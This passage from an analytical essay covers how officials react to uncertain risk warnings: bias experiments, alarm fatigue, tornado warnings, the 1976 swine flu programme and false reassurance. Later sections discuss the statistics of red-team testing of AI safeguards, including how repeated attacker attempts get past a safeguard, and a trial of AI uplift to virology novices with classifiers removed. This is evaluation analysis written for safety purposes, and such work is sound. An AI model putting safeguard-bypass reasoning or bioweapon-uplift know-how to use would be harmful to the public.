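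The evidence for variance neglect is weaker. People seemed to react too little to the width of the margins, but the effect was statistically clear in only one of three regressions. Estimating the bias person by person gave a clearer result, though the values varied widely. Only 55% of answers implied a k between 0 and 1, so many people either moved away from the evidence or overshot it. In a simulation, a reader with both biases who had read six typical studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 for an unbiased reader, and would have a 95% range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

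Participants did respond to imprecision when they had money to divide. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of them to split a small fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and later carried out one of the splits, chosen at random. Cash transfers received 36% on average. Wide margins of error around the cash-transfer results cut that share by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for research by 5.7. Columbia Business School describes another experiment, in which 900 officials from 657 Brazilian municipalities were willing to pay about $36 on average to learn the results of an evaluation of a programme for young children. An adviser with weak evidence should therefore probably offer the minister a study to fund, because she may accept it even if the weakness of the evidence barely affects her estimate.

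### Climate negotiators in Paris

In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues questioned 217 policymakers who were about to use such forecasts at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. More than half were active negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. Each gave probabilities for four bands of global warming by 2100: below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C and above 4°C. They then saw what the major climate models predicted for one path of emissions and gave probabilities for that path.

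About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards them and 18% didn't move. On average, their answers stayed closer to their original views than to the forecasts. A comparison group of 140 European MBA students, who had trained for a simulated climate negotiation, started from similar views but moved further.

Several things could explain the difference. The policymakers were more confident in their starting views, with a median of 5 on a seven-point scale against the students' 4. Active negotiators ended up further from the forecasts than other policymakers at the conference, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. The forecasts also assumed a given path of emissions, and negotiators who thought that path unlikely may have adjusted their answers to reflect that doubt. Bosetti and colleagues could not tell these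 explanations apart. A minister who hears from an adviser that "if the company releases the model openly, the chance is 5%" might similarly adjust the figure if she doubts that the company will release it.

Overconfidence makes people revise their estimates too little in response to new evidence. In the formula, an official who thinks her own margin of error is 1 when it is really 3 will use a k of 0.1 for a study that deserves 0.5. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that statements these officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time. Friedman measured the officials' own judgements, not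 their response to advice. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

The way Bosetti and colleagues drew the forecasts also mattered. Every policymaker saw a box that covered the middle 90% of the models' predictions, with a line for the mean. Some also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and others saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model's dot were more likely to end up with estimates near the forecasts in every band except the one above 4°C, although policymakers found the three charts equally credible. The choice of chart made no difference to the students, so testing the charts only on students would have missed the effect on policymakers.

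The Paris conference also shows that policymakers' estimates may not predict their actions. Before they saw the forecasts, the policymakers' median probability for warming below 2°C was 8%. The conference then adopted an agreement to keep warming well below 2°C. A government can rationally aim for something it doesn't expect, but this means nobody could have inferred either the agreement or the negotiators' beliefs from the other.

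### Large numbers and weak evidence

Officials find severity hard to weigh even when the figures are undisputed. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) showed 191 US federal officials descriptions of invented government programmes and asked for the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed a final outcome, such as health, or only an intermediate one.

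When one programme had ten times the impact of another, officials valued it only about twice as highly. (The elasticity, the exponent that relates value to impact, was 0.33, and 10 to the power 0.33 is about 2.1.) Members of the public were even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

This insensitivity may be partly a matter of preference, because an official might value launching a programme whatever its size. But the elasticity rose by 0.26 when officials saw two versions of a programme side by side, and by 0.20 when they saw the annual cost per person helped, which suggests that they also had trouble with the arithmetic. Toma and Bell tested benefits, and officials may respond differently to deaths. If they respond in the same way, a disaster a thousand times as deadly will seem only about ten times as bad. An adviser can allow for this by presenting the new risk next to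 a familiar one, or by working out what a measure would cost per death it is expected to prevent.

Officials seem to pay even less attention to the quality of evidence. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos asked 1,713 US local officials to choose between pairs of invented programmes, each described in a table of up to 15 features (*What policymakers want*, 2026). The researchers varied the features at random to estimate how much each one affected the choice.

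| Change in the table | Change in the chance that an official recommends the programme |
|---|---|
| From no effect to a large effect | +28 percentage points |
| From unfavourable to favourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| From a statistically insignificant to a significant result | +4.2 |
| From 20 people in the study to 5,000 | +3.2 |
| From focus groups to a randomised experiment | +2.2 (could be chance) |

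Officials were as impressed by a large effect from a focus group as by one from a randomised experiment, even though a focus group can hardly measure an effect. They also rated the evidence for a programme as sounder when its effect was large, with everything else equal, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. The same could easily happen with warnings, so that a minister who hears of a possible million deaths assumes that someone must have studied the matter thoroughly.

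The sample is weak, since only 0.7% of the officials emailed took part and only 2.5% of participants held elected office. But participants saw the study's method and size and still made little use of either. This suggests that adding a line about the evidence to a briefing won't be enough, and that the adviser should also explain what the evidence implies, such as how much a trial could change the estimate.

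Some people also misread margins of error. Vivalt and Coville offered 877 online workers the chance to buy study results of varying precision before a guessing game with prizes. A player who calculated the results' value would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. On average, participants offered 22 and 17. When shown sample sizes instead of the equivalent margins, they offered 26 and 15, slightly closer to the calculated values. They also paid more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that carried the same information, presumably because the higher percentage sounded better. Sample sizes may therefore be easier to grasp than intervals, though the local officials' answers show that this advantage is limited.

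### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Most research on trust has used members of the public. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, which compared a figure alone with the same figure plus a range or a verbal caveat. One text gave UK unemployment as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

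Pooling the four online experiments gave the following effects, in standard deviations, compared with the bare figure.

| Response | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the figure as uncertain | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (could be chance) | −0.21 |

Readers trusted a figure slightly less when it came with a range, which is reasonable if they hadn't realised that the figure was uncertain. They trusted the people behind it about as much as before. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both more than the range did. Writing "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty either. In the experiment on migration, people who favoured immigration and people who opposed it reacted similarly to the uncertainty.

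The fifth experiment took place on the BBC News website in October 2019. In a live article, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians who produced it as much as the other readers did.

These results support giving a minister a range, but the ranges tested were mostly narrow. The widest was 17,000 to 215,000, around an estimated fall in unemployment of 116,000. Even then, readers kept their trust in the figure when they saw the range with the central estimate, but trusted it less when they saw only the range. Advisers on new technologies can often defend a range but no central estimate, so they have to use the format that lowered trust.

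Readers' sense of how uncertain a figure was also did not change significantly when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of its range. Without context, a minister may react to "0.5% to 2%" much as she would to "0.1% to 10%", although the narrower range could settle a decision that the wider one leaves open. The adviser needs to tell her what to do if the true figure is at the top of the range and what to do if it is at the bottom.

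All five experiments dealt with a margin around a measured figure. They did not test what happens when a source admits that the evidence itself is poor, for instance that an estimate comes from the judgement of six specialists. For a risk like that of a new AI model, such an admission is more common than a stated margin, and van der Bles and colleagues leave it to future research.

The reason for the uncertainty matters too. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, cites a 2020 review by Gustafson and Rice which found that people react worst when experts disagree. Technical uncertainty, which comes from limited data or imperfect methods, often does the source no harm. Advisers on frontier AI face both kinds. "The testers ran only 40 trials" is technical, while "half the specialists think this is impossible" is a disagreement and will probably harm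 the adviser more. She can't honestly present the disagreement as a margin of error, and the minister would soon learn of it from the press anyway. But she can explain which question a trial would settle and which one the specialists would still dispute.

In the Paris experiment, showing negotiators a dot for each climate model moved their estimates closer to the forecasts. An adviser can't assume that showing a dot for each AI expert would work the same way. A minister who accepts that differences between models reflect the limits of current science could still see differences between experts as a quarrel.

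### When the news gets worse

An adviser who states a range may lose a little trust at first but be better off later if the truth turns out worse than her central estimate. Stedtnitz and colleagues tested this on 2,165 people in the UK on 22 December 2020, during the first COVID-19 vaccinations. Participants read a manufacturer's estimate of either the safety or the effectiveness of an invented vaccine. One group saw a single figure, another saw the figure with a range, and a third saw both with an explanation of why the figure could not be exact. All three groups then read an update that put the vaccine at the bad end of the range. For example, the rate of serious side effects was now 6 in 10,000 instead of the estimated 2.

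At the first stage, stating the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only negative effect was that people who read the range with the explanation rated the vaccine as less safe, by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. This could be because the explanation mentioned side effects that might appear after the trials.

After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen a single figure. On safety, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The range made people more likely to say the update was what they had expected, which is how Stedtnitz and colleagues thought it would help. But their opinion of the vaccine itself still fell by about as much as everybody else's.

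The benefit is therefore real but modest, and the experiment's conditions favored the communicator. Participants answered both parts in one sitting, with no journalists or opponents to tell them what the update meant. They reported their intentions, and their actual behavior may differ. The researchers did not measure whether people still trusted the manufacturer. The bad news also always fell inside the stated range. An adviser as overconfident as Friedman's officials would often state ranges that exclude the true value, and the experiment gives no reason to think such ranges would protect her.

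Earlier studies disagree about how stated uncertainty affects people's willingness to act. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite one in which people were less willing to act on climate change when the chance of extreme weather was given as a range. In another, stating the uncertainty in weather forecasts led people to take more precautions when these were worthwhile and fewer when they weren't. The results may differ because people who use weather forecasts soon learn whether a precaution was worthwhile, while a minister facing a new technology cannot find out that quickly.

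### Legislators and an unprecedented technology

None of these experiments concerned AI, and hardly any of the participants were legislators. The samples of officials are still useful because legislators and ministers often rely on similar staff. An official who misreads a warning may pass it on to a minister without its uncertainty range.

The officials' biases also look much like everyone else's. Vivalt and Coville found no clear difference between policymakers and online workers in either bias they studied, though they had so few policymakers that they could have missed a moderate one. Toma and Bell's federal officials were somewhat more sensitive to impact than the public, but the same aids helped both groups. Evidence from the public is therefore a reasonable starting point for understanding how legislators misjudge numbers, but a worse guide to how they respond to a particular chart,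 as the Paris experiment showed, or to what they will do once their party has taken a position.

The officials in these studies mostly judged familiar kinds of programme, but many legislators will have no firm view of a new technology's risk. That means a large a in the formula, which makes k close to 1, so whoever briefs them first could largely set their estimate. Vivalt and Coville found that people who knew less about a programme moved their estimates further towards the evidence. They also warn that people who overreact to early, imprecise studies can become so confident that better studies no longer change their minds. With a new technology, the early evidence is usually the weakest, so an adviser giving the first briefing has particular reason to say that she expects her estimate to change.

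The effect of the preference for good news is harder to predict for a dangerous technology. In the experiment, good news meant that a programme worked better than expected. For a dangerous technology, it could mean that a test found less danger than expected, and legislators would then accept reassurance more readily than alarm. But a legislator who has campaigned against the technology may welcome a frightening result.

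Whether legislators act will also depend on factors outside an adviser's estimate, such as how easily a measure fits existing processes. The local officials whom Spohn and colleagues surveyed were 5.4 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme that fitted existing processes, a larger difference than for any improvement in evidence. Legislators may therefore be more likely to act on a warning if an existing agency could carry out the proposed measure next month than on a better-supported warning whose proposed measure needs a new law.

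To find out which of the four responses has failed, an adviser can ask the official to write down an estimate of the risk before the briefing. Afterwards, she can ask for a new estimate, what the range meant, and what the official plans to do. If the estimate hasn't changed, the official may distrust the evidence, be defending a position, or have answered a different question, and each of these needs a different reply.

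## Alarm fatigue and the cost of false alarms

Policymakers may ignore even a well-supported warning if earlier warnings were false alarms. An agency that warns of rare harms at the right threshold will mostly raise false alarms, and these are expensive even while people still respond. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours, worth $2.7 billion, under tornado warnings each year between 1996 and 2004. If people stop responding, the agency also loses the benefit of its true alarms.

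### Cry-wolf, fatigue and competing worries

In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less because earlier warnings were false. In alarm fatigue, they respond less because they have received so many warnings, whether or not those were false. People may also respond less because they have started to worry about something else, even if an agency has issued only one warning and it was correct.

Suppose three agencies warn officials about similar dangers. Agency A issues 4 warnings in a year, 3 of them false. Agency B issues 40, 30 of them false, and agency C issues 40, 10 of them false. If officials respond less to B than to A, the likely cause is the number of warnings, since three quarters of each agency's warnings were false. If they respond less to B than to C, the likely cause is the false alarms. If their response to all three agencies drops in the week a large bank collapses, the likely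 cause is competition for attention.

The right remedy depends on why officials stop heeding warnings. Agency C could reduce fatigue by sending fewer warnings, but this would do little for an agency that officials distrust. That agency needs to be right more often or to explain its mistakes. An agency that lowers its warning threshold usually increases both the number of warnings and the share that are false, so it can rarely tell from its own records which of the two is causing officials to stop heeding them.

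### Laboratory experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the best-known laboratory work on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would soon receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. After this single false alarm, measurements such as heart rate showed less fear at the second threat. But the experiments measured only fear, and a person who is less afraid may still take shelter.

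Explaining a false alarm seems to limit the damage. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note that draws on Breznitz, states that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. Repeated false alarms are harder to overcome.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested decisions rather than fear. Students played managers deciding on each of 60 nights whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a frost cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice based on a different threshold for each group. Some students also saw the probability of frost. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for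 354 students. A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more often than those of students who didn't receive it.

| Aid advised salting if the chance of frost was at least | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
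| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Roulston and Smith had proposed a higher warning threshold for an audience that dislikes false alarms. In this experiment, raising it from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to compliance, trust or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability to the advice worked better. With the 20% threshold, students who always followed the advice would have had an average expected cost of $920 a night, compared with $1,084 for students who had no advice. Students who received only the advice averaged $1,050, achieving about a fifth of the possible saving, while those who also saw the probability averaged $991, achieving more than half.

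The experiment is weaker as a test of the cry-wolf effect. The share of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68%, while the number of alarms varied almost fourfold. The poor results at the 10% threshold could be due to distrust or fatigue, or students may have noticed that advice to salt on 56 nights out of 60 contains very little information. At the 40% threshold, they may have been reacting to the 11 frosts the aid missed.

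### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence outside the laboratory, because US forecasters issue many of them and record which were false alarms (about three quarters).

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States that differed in the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more. They controlled for other factors, such as tornado strength, but had no data on whether people took shelter.

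*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) offers a possible explanation. In a large regional survey, people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. How accurate they thought the warnings were depended partly on their area's actual history of warnings and tornadoes. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so an agency that raises its warning threshold to avoid false alarms may still lose trust.

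Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people about what they had done during 17 severe-weather events, within about a month of each event. The odds that someone had taken any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the share of warnings that were false alarms was ten percentage points higher. But people's beliefs about how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. This fits poorly with the usual cry-wolf account, in which people ignore warnings because they have come to think them unreliable.

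*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in twelve southeastern states and found no cry-wolf effect or alarm fatigue. Neither the share of a county's warnings that were false nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who take shelter each time notice when nothing happens. When asked how false alarms affected them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them.

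### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict between the two surveys. Trainor and colleagues' result implies that the odds of acting fall 18% for every ten-point rise in the false-alarm rate, whereas the margins of error in Lim and colleagues' surveys rule out a fall of more than about 3% in one pair and 6% in the other. However, Trainor and colleagues' 804 respondents lived in only 17 counties, so the result depends on 17 false-alarm rates and could reflect some other difference between those counties. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people soon after the event, while Lim and colleagues asked about tornadoes that people may have remembered poorly.

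The deaths that Simmons and Sutter studied are even harder to reconcile with the later survey. Suppose 60% of people normally take shelter, and doing so cuts their risk of death by 80%. For a drop in sheltering alone to raise deaths by 12–29%, the share who shelter would have to fall to between 52% and 41%. A survey of thousands of people should have detected a fall that large. Perhaps people have changed since the period Simmons and Sutter studied, which began in 1986, or places with many false alarms are more dangerous for reasons their data did not capture.

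People also disagree with forecasters, and with one another, about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning issued without good reason, which a few of them called a lie. Officially, a warning is false even if the tornado strikes just outside the warned area, but a resident who sees wrecked houses in the next town may well think the forecasters were right. Nobody routinely tells the public which warnings were false or why. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings in most areas were false.

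Forecasters therefore get contradictory advice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had raised their threshold for warnings, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons saw merit in the change, but Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue the warning when in doubt. Their advice seems the better default, because the evidence of harm from false alarms is weak and inconsistent. Fear of fatigue can also do harm, since agencies that expect the public to tire of warnings may be tempted to delay them or play down the danger, as Mackie (2016) points out in *‘Deaf Ears’*.

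### The 1976 swine flu programme

Governments seldom receive dozens of warnings about the same danger from one source. They are more likely to remember a single expensive false alarm, such as the American swine flu programme of 1976. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed it from interviews with the officials and scientists involved. (Fineberg later chaired the review of the 2009 pandemic.)

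Early in 1976, influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died after leaving his sickbed to join a march. Laboratories found that he and several others had a type of swine influenza virus that had not spread among people since the 1920s. Blood tests later suggested that several hundred recruits had caught it. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans.

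On 13 March, David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, sent his superiors a memo recommending vaccination for the whole population. It described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter, a phrase as vague as the "serious possibility" that had startled the State Department in 1951. The warning became stronger as officials passed it up, although no new evidence had arrived. Within days, David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, told the White House budget director that a major epidemic would come that autumn and was projected to kill a million Americans.

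President Gerald Ford received a comparison with the 1918 pandemic instead of an estimate of how likely a new pandemic was or how severe it would be. When Neustadt and Fineberg later asked the experts what probability they had privately had in mind, the answers ranged from about 2% to 20%. Nobody knew how severe the disease would be, since one death among several hundred infected recruits is weak evidence about a whole population.

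On 24 March, Ford met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the creators of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and everyone agreed. He then offered to see anyone with doubts in private, but nobody came. Ford couldn't tell from the vote how likely the scientists thought a pandemic was, because one who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 20% could both raise their hands. Ford announced that day that the government would vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

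Russell Alexander, a member of Sencer's advisory committee, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until a dangerous pandemic was clearly under way. He spoke so mildly that other members barely remembered his suggestion. A serious objection to his plan was that influenza can cross a country in weeks, so the government might not have been able to distribute the vaccine in time. But storing the vaccine would have let the government reconsider before injecting anyone.

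Insurers refused to cover the vaccine manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries. Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people had died soon after getting their injections in Pittsburgh. The deaths were probably a coincidence, but several states suspended vaccination. In December, the government stopped the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Swine flu never reappeared. Researchers later estimated the extra risk of the syndrome at just under one case per 100,000 people, which implies up to 400 extra cases among the more than 40 million people vaccinated.

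Public health authorities also lost much of their credibility through the failure, as Neustadt and Fineberg report, and it put other vaccinations at risk. Some of the vaccine that officials withheld after the programme stopped also protected against a different strain, which broke out that winter. Joseph Califano had been health secretary for less than two weeks when he had to decide whether to release it. He released it for people at high risk and removed Sencer from his post.

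If vaccination would have saved 20,000 lives in a pandemic, the original warning justified buying the vaccine in March as a precaution. At a 2% probability of a pandemic, the expected benefit was 400 lives, at about $340,000 each. At 20%, it was 4,000 lives, at about $34,000 each. By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without an outbreak. If this cut the probability tenfold, the expected benefit had fallen to between 40 and 400 lives, and officials had good reason to keep the vaccine in storage. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise the officials for deciding more in March than they had to and for making no plans to reconsider.

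### When a heeded warning looks false

Swine flu did not appear in countries that had vaccinated nobody, so vaccination can't explain its absence from the United States. In other cases, the warning may be why nothing happened. People often call this the prevention paradox, although the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used that term for a measure that helps a population greatly but each person only slightly.

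Suppose an agency issues 100 warnings, each about a hazard with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and the precautions taken in response prevent 90% of the disasters, which reduces the expected number from 30 to 3. Someone who counts only outcomes will conclude that about 97 warnings were false, although about 27 of them prevented a disaster. More effective precautions would make even more of the warnings look false.

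A vaccine or a restriction on an AI model can prevent the event people were warned about, and then there is no proof that the warning was right. Tornado warnings don't have this problem because hiding in a basement doesn't stop a tornado, so everyone can find out later whether it came.

The Year 2000 computer problem is a disputed example of a false alarm. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong. Many of the people who did the repairs think they prevented a disaster. Sceptics reply that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late, spent much less and also had few problems.

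Sceptics are right to look at countries that started repairs late, because both sides would expect a quiet New Year in places that had made the repairs. But those countries also used software that manufacturers had already fixed for everybody else. Some unrepaired faults also caused harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Repairs to critical systems were probably worthwhile, but much of the other spending may not have been. An agency that expects this kind of argument should record the faults it finds during repairs, since those records may later be the only evidence that the danger was real.

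### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other concerns

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Warnings could have this effect even if they were all accurate. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

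Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than catastrophic risks in any case.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, in which people have a fixed amount of worry about AI and each new danger uses some of it up. But participants could rate every risk as very worrying, while a parliamentary committee with time for one bill has to choose. Its members might be equally concerned about two problems and still neglect one. To test for that kind of crowding out, researchers would have to ask officials to divide a limited budget or agenda after reading the warnings.

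### Rare dangers that take years to resolve

A tornado warning usually expires within the hour, so people soon learn whether it was a false alarm. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe by 2100 can't turn out to be a false alarm before then, and a warning without a date never can. Critics still accuse AI experts of crying wolf, and an impatient listener may count every year without a catastrophe against the experts.

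A minister might think the yearly chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Ten years without a disaster should then lower her confidence in the 1% figure only from 50% to about 48%. If she has dismissed the danger altogether by then, she has reacted far more strongly than the evidence warrants.

Alarm fatigue could start much sooner, because people can tire of warnings before anyone knows whether they were true. Lim and colleagues found no fatigue, but this is only mildly reassuring. Their participants' counties had received an average of about 13 tornado warnings in five years, whereas an official who works on technology may read about the dangers of AI every week.

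A single false alarm about an extreme danger can have lasting effects, though not always apathy. In 2018 the state of Hawaii mistakenly announced an incoming missile, and 38 minutes passed before people got the all-clear. UC Irvine reports that anxiety on Twitter persisted even after officials posted corrections, and that some people did not know whether to believe them. Repeated false alarms may instead lead to hesitation. A resident of Carnation, Washington, which has a history of false siren alarms, told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real (*Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*). A minister who commissions another review after each warning may be doing something similar, and whether this is sensible depends on how much time there is.

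Stating probabilities, the most successful remedy in the salting experiment, may not work for rare dangers. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* also reports that people understood and trusted tornado warnings better when the warnings included probabilities. But in earlier versions of the salting task, where salting was worthwhile above about 17%, students who saw a probability of 17–23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature forecast. LeClerc suggests also stating how much higher the risk is than usual. For example, by one estimate smokers have only a 1.25% risk of lung cancer, but that is nearly six times the risk for non-smokers. Such comparisons can also make people too cautious, and with a new technology there may be no usual risk to compare with. An adviser who gives a minister a low probability, such as 2%,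 should therefore also tell her the probability above which a precaution is worthwhile. Otherwise she may take the low number as a reason to do nothing.

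## False reassurance

A message is falsely reassuring if it leaves its audience more confident of safety than the evidence justifies. This can happen even if every sentence in the message is true. Suppose an adviser tells a minister, "We tested the model and found no evidence that it helps novices build weapons." If the test was one afternoon with three volunteers, the statement is true, but it will probably make the minister less worried without giving her a good reason to be. Issues in Science and Technology points out that expert knowledge can have negative value if it creates unwarranted confidence.

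Harm that follows a reassurance doesn't by itself make the reassurance false. As with alarms, that depends on what the adviser knew at the time.

### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

"No evidence of harm" can mean that researchers searched hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. A search that finds nothing is evidence of no harm only if it would probably have found the harm had it existed. Statisticians call a study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size its power.

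Suppose a minister thinks a product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a study then finds no evidence of harm. If such studies wrongly report harm for 5% of harmless products, her new estimate of the probability that the product is harmful should depend on the study's power as follows.

| Chance that the study would detect real harm | Probability of harm after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
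| No study | 50% |
| 36% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

An adviser could truthfully say "there is no evidence of harm" in all four cases. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is only roughly right, because a search that finds no harm is some evidence that there is none, and the better the search, the stronger that evidence. A minister who is told there is no evidence of harm should ask how likely the researchers were to find the harm if it existed.

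### What 300 clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer tests an AI model's safeguard 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher rate would make that result even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

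A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 tests can't show that it is. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a million uses.

Even the 1% bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. If the 300 tests are 30 rewordings of each of ten questions, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has effectively run ten tests, and the bound is 26%. If 2% of real uses are in a language the testers never tried, the tests provide no direct evidence about those uses, and all 20,000 of them in every million could fail. If the people marking the tests notice only half the failures, the bound doubles from 1% to 2%.

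Attackers are the hardest users to represent in a test because they keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An adviser who reports "no failures in 300 tests" should therefore also state the upper bound on the failure rate, how the testers chose their questions, and whether anyone was trying to break the safeguard.

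### The trial of novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in summer 2025 that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance, using a harmless virus, on tasks that modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

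On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Yet a journalist could truthfully write that AI gave novices no significant help.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the table above, a minister who had put the chance of such an effect at 50% before the trial should still put it at about 40%.

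The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

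The trial provides some evidence of no harm. The models of mid-2025 probably did not multiply an average novice's success at such a task by much more than 2.6. Completing the core tasks also remained rare with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%. In 2025, a chatbot could not turn most untrained people into competent virologists within two months.

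However, the trial doesn't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, or that it helps people with some training much more. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Real attackers could be more skilled and have more time, though they would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. As of early October 2026, no comparable laboratory trial with that year's stronger models seems to have appeared.

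A developer could truthfully say from these data that it "cannot rule out" that AI helps novices, and a critic could say almost as truthfully that there is "no evidence" it does. An adviser could instead tell the minister, "In 2025, AI did not make this work easy for novices. The trial was too small to detect a doubling of their chances of success, and nobody has published a repeat with current models."

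### BSE in Britain

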